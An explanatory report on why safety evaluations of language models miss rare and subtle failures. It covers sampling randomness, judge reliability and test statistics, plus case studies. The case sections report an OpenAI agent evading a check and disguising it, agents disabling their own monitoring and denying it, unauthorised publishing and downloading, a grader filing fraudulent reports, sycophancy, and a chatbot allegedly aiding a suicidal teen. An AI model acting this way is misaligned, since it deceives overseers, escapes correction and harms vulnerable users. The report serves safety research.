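# Detecting intermittent, low-signal safety failures that standard evaluations miss

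## What these failures are and how models are usually tested

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to decline dangerous requests and to respond with care to people in distress, then test the models before release. These tests miss some harmful behaviour because it occurs only occasionally or does not look harmful.

An *intermittent failure* is harmful behaviour that a model shows on some runs, wordings or conversations and not on others that look alike. A *low-signal failure* is one that is hard to recognise from any single message, because the evidence is faint, indirect or spread over many turns. (A turn is one user message with the model's reply.)

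Intermittent failures and low-signal failures need different remedies. An assistant might give out working instructions for a poison once in every few thousand attempts. Anyone who read that reply would recognise the failure, but a tester will probably never see it. Another assistant might agree a little more each evening with a lonely user's belief that the neighbours are spying on him. It may do this with every such user, so a tester could produce the failure at will and still mark each reply as kind and harmless. The user may not notice anything wrong either. Running the test more often helps catch the first failure but not the second. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, treats single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harms as different in kind, partly because the timescale affects whether the person can perceive the harm.

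### Why the same prompt gets different replies

A language model writes its reply to a prompt one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single unlikely draw near the start can lead to a very different reply.

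A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature *T* above zero, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reply to a dangerous request must begin with either "Sorry" (probability 0.999) or "Sure" (0.001). At temperature 1, one run in a thousand begins with "Sure". At temperature 0.5, about one in a million does. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. But if "Sure" were the more probable opening, lowering the temperature would make the failure more common, and at temperature 0 it would happen on every run.

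Even at temperature 0, a model can give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) attributes the changing order to whatever else is running on the same graphics chip. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines, attributes it more specifically to servers processing users' requests in batches, because batch size varies with the load and affects the order of the arithmetic. The lab gave one model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. With software that kept the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical,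 which is good evidence for He's explanation. In a long conversation these small differences compound, since each reply becomes part of the text that the next one builds on. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports high unreliability at temperature 0 for this reason.

### How developers test and monitor models

The usual safety test is a single-turn benchmark, in which a tester gives the model each prompt on a fixed list, normally once, and scores the reply. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes one called AILuminate. Its official English test has 12,000 private prompts across twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction.

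When a prompt is dangerous, the tester generally wants a refusal, a reply that declines the request or steers it somewhere safe. Models can also refuse too much, so developers keep a second list of prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, and count the over-refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report released with two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers both kinds of prompt in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic also runs multi-turn tests, in which another language model plays the user, following a written brief that sets out a persona, a goal and some tactics.

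A judge is a language model or a person that labels replies or conversations as harmful or not, sometimes with a middle category for partial help. A judge's reliability has to be measured. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Claude to judge replies from five models by other companies, and had a person label 185 of the replies without seeing Claude's verdicts. Claude and the person agreed on whether replies were unsafe with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

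A second model judge, GPT-4o, scored 250 of the replies and matched Claude on 95.2% of them. But one judge flagged 21 replies as unsafe and the other flagged 19, which implies that they agreed on only 14 of the 26 replies that either flagged. When failures are scarce, nearly all the agreement is on easy cases. The choice of judge can also change the reported results. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 876 harmful prompts twenty times each at a range of temperatures. One judge's verdict changed between runs on 32% of the prompts, while another judge's verdict on the same replies changed on 27.3%.

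In red-teaming, people or programs attack the model and adjust their approach to its replies, looking for the worst behavior they can get from it. For Fable 5.1, the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts to see whether the model would help with cyberattacks. Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible. It cannot measure how often the failure will happen in ordinary use because, as Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the attacker keeps reshaping the prompts to cause it.

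Once a model is in use, a message-level filter can check each message on its own and block those that look dangerous. A conversation-level classifier scores the whole conversation so far. Research has mostly focused on single messages, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that even studies of deliberate attacks usually count success or failure turn by turn. Three measures describe how well any detector works: recall, the share of real failures that it flags; false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags; and precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real failures.

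Production monitoring means checking production traffic, the conversations that real users have with a deployed model, either as they happen or afterwards. In a staged test, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. Monitoring has the large advantage of avoiding this problem, because the conversations are not tests. The drawback is that it finds a failure only after a user has encountered it.

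### Four ways a failure stays hidden

A failure may simply be rare. In a harmless example from the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they named Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Someone who tried the prompt once would almost certainly have concluded that the model always writes "Queens". Similarly, Broadwater points out that when a tester collects three or fewer replies per prompt, a prompt that occasionally causes a safety failure looks the same as one that never does.

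Wording can hide a failure too. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program but answer when asked how to stop one. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) documents benign requests that models refuse because of a single word. It finds that replacing the word also lowers refusal of harmful requests, though it shows this only in small models and with a slight rise in harmful content. An overall refusal score cannot reveal this because it treats every prompt as independent of its close paraphrases, as Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan observe in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025). Zhou and colleagues tested five models and found that between 5% and 13% of harmful requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the standard phrasing but an unsafe one in at least one of four rewordings.

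Other failures depend on what came earlier in the conversation. An assistant may answer "56" whenever a new user asks for seven times eight, but agree with a user who has insisted five times that the answer is 54. Tests made up only of opening questions can't detect this. On suicide and self-harm, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single-turn requests but behaved appropriately in only 60% (±14 points) of multi-turn conversations. The second figure rose to 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website. The gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of conversation, because the multi-turn test has its own grading rules and one bad reply fails the whole conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measures that effect more directly by keeping the harmful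 goal and the judge fixed. When a simulated user kept pressing, the share of safe replies from three freely downloadable models fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the fifty-first reply.

Finally, a judge may be shown the failure but be unable to recognise it. For example, a tutoring assistant might improve a pupil's essay one sentence at a time until it has written the whole thing. A judge that reads each reply separately would see only good advice. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the classifier also labelled each message separately. As the conversations went on, it generally labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe, while the model's replies got worse. They caution that a message labelled safe may still pursue the harmful goal through hints and references to earlier turns. A crude judge will miss much more obvious failures. Zhou and colleagues also tried a detector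 that only searched for set phrases. It labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe, whereas Claude labelled an average of between 8% and 13% unsafe for each phrasing.

### A running example

Suppose an assistant fails in 1 of every 20,000 conversations. Its developer tests it on a benchmark of 1,000 conversations, which has about a 5% chance of showing even one failure, and finds none. If the developer then releases the assistant into a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, it will fail about 500 times a day.

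These numbers are invented but plausible. A thousand conversations would be a large multi-turn test; Anthropic's suite for covert influence campaigns has 160, ten for each of sixteen scenarios. As for the failure rate, when Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

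The 5% figure depends on the benchmark conversations resembling those in the service. If they are milder or shorter, the chance may be nearer zero. If the developer has filled the benchmark with hard cases, the chance may be much higher, but then the result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

The rate of 1 in 20,000 is a prevalence, the share of all conversations in which the failure occurs, and the same prevalence can have different causes. Every conversation might carry the same tiny risk, or one odd phrasing that only 1 user in 20,000 chooses might fail every time. To tell these apart, a tester needs the *per-query risk*, the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt is harmful, over repeated sampling. (Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability.) If the risk is uniform, repeating any prompt often enough will expose the failure, but if only the odd phrasing fails,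 the tester has to try that phrasing to see it.

No single method handles all of this. The table matches each main kind of evidence with the question it can answer. The last kind, deployment simulation, uses an unreleased model to regenerate the replies in past real conversations.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Has this kind of failure happened to real users, and what led up to it? |
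| Probability theory | Which failure rates does a test with no failures rule out? |
| Repeated and reworded prompts | How high is the per-query risk, and how far does it move with the wording? |
| Simulated long conversations | Does a model that starts out safe stay safe as the turns add up? |
| Conversation-level classifiers | Can a detector recognise harm that no single message gives away? |
| Rare-event estimation | How often will a failure occur that is too rare to turn up in testing? |
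| Analysis of production traffic | What is the prevalence of a failure in actual use? |
| Deployment simulation | How often would the next model fail in conversations like those people already have? |

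## Failures that testing missed and use revealed

The clearest evidence that tests miss failures comes from failures that developers discovered only after people started using the model. In each of the four cases below, the developer published some account of what went wrong, so we can compare its tests with what happened later.

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Within days users were sharing very odd conversations with it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Bing* (2023) that the chatbot might be one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" uses of AI yet. The chatbot told a reporter from The Verge that it had taken control of its developers' webcams. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other, according to *Bing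 Unbound* (2023), a roundup by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Microsoft's response, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023), reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, but it reported no experiment to separate these two causes. It also did not describe its tests before launch, beyond remarking that it could not improve such a product solely in the lab, so the Bing case does not show which tests missed the failure that appeared in use.

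Ordinary feedback gave little warning. Microsoft said that 71% of the early users were giving Bing's AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023), it reported that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. If the chatbot had misbehaved in all of those chats and no others, misbehavior would still have affected only about 1% of chats.

Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and fifty per day, and by clearing the conversation from the model's context between sessions. The session cap kept users well short of 15 questions but didn't correct whatever went wrong in the model. It also cut off harmless long chats, and Microsoft had loosened it by 21 February (OnMSFT, 2023).

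### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, April 2025

By April 2025 ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). On 24 and 25 April the company gave them an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most widely used model. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

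*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking more about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update.

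The A/B test was badly suited to detecting this failure because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the rewards used to train the update. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so a model that learned to win approval by agreeing would tend to do well in the test. A larger test would only have made the misleading result more precise.

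*The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) recounts that users quickly noticed the fawning replies and shared screenshots of them. OpenAI was also watching early usage, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The response was probably fast partly because hundreds of millions of people had used the old version the week before and could tell that the new one was different. Someone who had used only the sycophantic version would have had nothing to compare it with.

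The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but it does not show which part of the update did. OpenAI had combined several changes, including the new reward and better use of memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company promised to add sycophancy tests, to let concerns about personality or deception block a release even when the metrics looked good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first.

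### Long conversations and the Raine lawsuit, August 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Maria and Matt Raine, later found months of his conversations with ChatGPT, and in August they sued OpenAI. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025), they allege that he began telling the chatbot about his mental health in November 2024 and about suicide in January 2025, and that it advised him on methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from letting his parents know. The family's lawyers also say they tested several chatbots and found the problem worse in GPT-4o, the model he used. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and Gizmodo reports no figures for it. An OpenAI spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company was reviewing the filing.

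In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies that they should have blocked. It referred to recent "heartbreaking cases" without naming any, and did not say that either fault occurred in Adam Raine's conversations.

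According to its post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI checks how models answer questions about suicide before releasing them. But a model can pass such a check and still fail after hundreds of messages, and OpenAI's August statement gives no measurements of how reliability changes with conversation length. OpenAI published some that October. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026), a viewpoint article in a mental health journal, reports that in a test of up to 40 turns, the August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was steadier. This supports OpenAI's admission, although Adam Raine used a different model.

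Without such measurements, a cluster of terrible outcomes among heavy users would not prove that safeguards weaken during long conversations. Suppose every reply had the same 1-in-5,000 risk of being harmful, no matter how late it came in the conversation. A user who received five replies would have a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one, while a user who received 1,500 would have a 26% chance. Heavy users would then dominate the case reports even though the model never got worse. (According to Morrin, Adam Raine sent more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.) To tell whether safeguards weaken or heavy users just receive more replies, a tester has to compare the risk of a single reply early and late in a conversation, as Salmani and Lewis did.

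The changes OpenAI announced in August were mostly plans. The company was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations, studying how to carry them over between conversations, and adjusting the thresholds at which its classifiers block a reply. It also promised parental controls and easier access to emergency services.

One of OpenAI's examples shows that a failure of this kind may be hard to recognise. A user who has gone two nights without sleep says excitedly that he has realised he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might take this for play, or respond with curiosity and so subtly reinforce the belief. Morrin goes further and argues that people can deteriorate without any overtly unsafe text, through lost sleep, compulsive use or withdrawal from other people. If that is right, even a judge that reads the whole transcript will miss some of the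 harm, because it does not appear there.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI, July 2026

By 2026 companies were using models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such agent, an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI ran its usual pre-deployment tests, then allowed its own staff limited, monitored use of the model. During that use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that the tests had missed.

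Much of it came from persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Once, it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally. Another time, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When an automated check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing, but told the user that it was avoiding the check. OpenAI observed that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the result would not be.

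OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far on a task and can pause the work and alert the user. The company had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained the model to remember them, the model behaved well for longer. This is better evidence about a cause than the Bing or Raine cases offer, because OpenAI changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change, though it published no figures.

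Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too low for at least one of them, a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first. OpenAI noted that the model would not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in a replay, partly because of randomness. Because the set was also small, it is hard to say how much the safeguards had improved. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

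In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the decisions to pause and to publish but wrote that none of the failures was exactly unexpected. People could plausibly have foreseen that a more persistent model would push harder against restrictions, and if so, OpenAI could have written at least some of its new tests beforehand. The experience therefore shows only that the tests OpenAI had at the time missed these failures, not that testing could never have found them.

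### The incidents that followed

In September 2026 OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behaviour and a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four newest had all happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

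In one of those four, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The automated grader that scored its work did not consistently flag this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a grader misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. A grader also misbehaved on 6 October, when it tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

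OpenAI described two further cases on 20 October. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, and that another removed a monitor from a program and then denied it. Both agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to do this. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A company that finds incidents through monitoring tends to miss those in which the monitoring was off, so the published count is best read as a minimum.

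### From cases to rates

A well-documented case shows that a failure can happen. The cases above also suggest looking for more failures in long conversations, long tasks and rewards based on approval. But none of them shows how often failures happen. OpenAI's 19 incidents might have come from ten thousand agent runs or a hundred million, which would be very different problems. A growing list of cases doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting worse, since the list also grows when a company looks harder or publishes more.

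The cases that become public are not a random sample either. Reporters interested in strange behaviour helped expose Bing's failures, and the Raines' case became known through a lawsuit. OpenAI chooses most of the agent cases that become public, but in September 2026 outsiders exposed an incident in which its agents had written to several websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), and the company replied that no clear standard yet existed for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that month that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. All these routes favour dramatic failures, so a chatbot that slightly worsens thousands of people's sleep is unlikely to reach a newspaper or a court.

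The cause of a failure is hard for people outside the developer to establish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need material that public reports usually leave out, such as activity logs and the model's written reasoning, and recommends that developers keep this material and provide it on request. Even full logs would not always be enough to establish the cause. Adam Raine had long conversations, was in distress, and used one particular model, and a single history cannot show what would have happened if any of these had been different.

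To study harm to mental health, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases as they arise, that consenting patients donate their chatbot transcripts, and that researchers link the transcripts to health records. Researchers could then compare what chatbots told patients with what happened to those patients afterwards. They would still need to know how many other people had similar conversations and came to no harm.

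## How much a clean test result can prove

If a developer tests for the right failure and does not find it, the failure either never happens or happens too rarely for the test to have caught it. Probability theory shows how rare it would have to be.

### The chance of catching a failure

If each of *n* independent test conversations fails with probability *p*, they all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

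This formula gives the 5% chance in the running example, where *p* is 1 in 20,000 and *n* is 1,000. To raise that chance to 95%, we set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*, which gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 60,000 conversations. Even a test of 20,000 conversations, which would produce one failure on average, has a 37% chance of producing none.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
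|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% | 59,914 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 299,572 |

These figures assume that the judge recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the developer needs about twice as many tests.

### The rule of three

In practice the developer does not know *p* and wants to know which failure rates a clean result makes implausible. The usual approach is to find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, and to treat any higher rate as ruled out. That means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 again, this time for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

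Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, which Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), is a dye that radiologists inject into patients. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of people, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new dye's true risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

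After a benchmark of 1,000 conversations with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The assistant in the running example actually fails 500 times a day, so the limit is correct but too high to be reassuring.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what evaluators had reason to believe about the rate before the test.

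In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a model with a clean score could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts, or about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that developers publish this limit instead of saying they saw no harmful replies.

Kaur also calculates how far a clean score should change someone's mind. If they are unsure whether a model fails on 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean run through AdvBench should reduce the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. If they are unsure whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result should reduce the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. A modest benchmark can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

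All these limits apply only to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean score on such prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless someone can show how the score relates to that rate. The benchmarks might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

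### When a few failures turn up

The same reasoning works when the test finds some failures. The upper end of the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the failure rate at which a test would find that many failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would find that many or more only 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which Kaur examines, lists harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. The observed rate is 1.2%, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

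A developer who cares only about the upper limit on the failure rate can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, as the rule of three does. With 1,000 tests, the limit is then 0.30% after no failures, 0.47% after one and 0.63% after two. One failure raises the limit, but the result is still useful.

Many AI papers calculate error bars with a simpler formula, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed rate. When *r* is zero, the error bar has zero width, so a clean test of just three prompts would seem to prove the model perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests and found that these error bars contained the true value less often than they should. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary and recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For a claim about safety,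 though, an interval that is slightly too wide is a smaller problem than one that is too narrow.

### Tests that resemble each other

So far we have treated every test as independent evidence, but real tests often reuse material. A developer may write 100 scenarios and run each one 10 times, or make dozens of prompts from one template. If a model handles a scenario well once, it will probably handle it well again, so the second run adds less information than the first.

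The correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario is 0 if one run's result doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all runs of a scenario give the same result. Suppose each result has variance *v*, and the developer adds up *m* results from one scenario. If the results were independent, the variance of the total would be *mv*. Correlation adds ρ*v* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. This factor is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits it to the survey statistician Kish.

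With 10 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 182 independent runs would. Repeating each scenario more times would hardly help. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), *k* replies to one prompt are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent replies, where ρ is the correlation. When ρ is 0.5, ten replies are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of replies is worth 2.

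The effect can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reanalysed the results of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%. Both tests measure ability, and the correlation in a safety test may be quite different. The Claude 2 test gives some evidence that it can be high. Anthropic collected five replies to each prompt, and on one of the four prompts it counted as failures, the model went wrong in about half of its replies.

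Kaur warns against putting the effective number of runs into the rule of three, because that number is an approximation for variances and not a real count of tests. A beta-binomial model is better. It gives each scenario its own failure rate and assumes that those rates follow a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped. For 100 scenarios with 10 clean runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the model gives an upper limit of about 1.0%, while the rule of three with 182 effective runs gives 1.6%. The model's limit would be 0.3% if the correlation were 0 and would rise to 3% if it were 1, because then only the number of scenarios would count.

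A clean test cannot show which of these limits is right, because when every run passes, the results do not vary and the developer cannot estimate the correlation from them. The developer has to either use an estimate from a similar test that did produce failures, or assume the worst case and count scenarios instead of runs.

### More prompts or more repeats

Two models can both fail 1% of the time in different ways. One might have a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, while the other always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. If a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each once, both models will fail about 10 times, and the tester can't tell them apart from the results.

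Repeated runs can tell the two models apart. If the tester runs each of the 10 failed prompts another 10 times, the first model will probably fail about once in those 100 runs, and the second will fail every time. The developer of the second model can then look for whatever the failed prompts have in common. That search wouldn't help fix the first model, because its failures aren't tied to particular prompts.

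However, it would be a mistake to start by repeating a single prompt. Three hundred different prompts have a 95% chance of exposing either model. Three hundred runs of one prompt have the same chance of exposing the first model but only a 1% chance of exposing the second, because the tester would have to pick a prompt that triggers the failure by luck.

New prompts are also better than repeats when the aim is to estimate the average failure rate. Let *B* be the variance in per-query risk between prompts, and *W* the average variance between replies to the same prompt. With *N* prompts and *m* replies to each, the variance of the estimated average is *B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nm*). If the budget allows *T* replies in total, *N* = *T*/*m* and the variance becomes (*mB* + *W*)/*T*. Each extra reply per prompt increases this variance if the risk differs at all between prompts. *Language Model Maps for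 Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result and concludes that the tester should collect one reply per prompt and use as many prompts as possible.

That conclusion depends on new prompts being free to write. An expert may need hours to write a realistic multi-turn scenario that costs only a few cents to run. If writing a scenario costs *c* times as much as running it once, the best number of runs per scenario is √(*cW*/*B*), or equivalently √(*c*(1 − ρ)/ρ). With a correlation of 0.5 and a scenario that costs 100 times as much to write as to run, the best number is ten. A developer that runs 100 scenarios ten times each may therefore have spent its money well, but it would be wrong to report the result as 1,000 independent tests.

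Testers who run out of prompts can repeat the ones they have. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking four times halves it, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Testers can also reword the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that differences between questions accounted for most of the variance. It recommends using all the available questions before adding new wordings, a plan that roughly halved the error.

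Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, developed a method for dividing a fixed budget between testing more tasks and repeating the same ones. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 replies from each model configuration, its confidence intervals were a median of 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling. Models often fail at coding tasks, so each reply is fairly informative. But with a failure that occurs once in 20,000 conversations, nearly every reply would pass, and no way of dividing 1,100 replies would help much.

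### Stopping early and testing again

The calculations above also assume that the developer fixed the number of tests in advance. Often people check results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) shows how badly this can mislead. It simulated an analyst who repeated a standard significance test after each new observation, using data that contained no real effect. The test had a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, but by the 500th observation the analyst had declared an effect in 70% of the simulations.

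Retaking a failed test causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's owner wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which required 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed, the engineers would fix the fault and could then restart the test. But software that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of passing each attempt. Over 100 attempts, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once, even if nobody had fixed anything.

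Littlewood and Wright propose counting the tests and failures from before a repair. They calculate that the software needs 4,602 simulated emergencies in total if it never fails, 6,635 if it fails once and 8,402 if it fails twice. If it first fails on number 1,000, the repaired software must handle another 5,635 without failing. This rule is lenient towards late failures, since a failure on the last of the original 4,602 leaves only 2,033 more. They therefore prefer a second rule, based on the chance of failure-free operation in future, which always requires a longer failure-free run after a failure than before it.

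Both rules assume that the repair did not make the software worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that this may be false. The assumption is riskier for a language model, because retraining a model to fix one kind of reply can change its replies to many other prompts.

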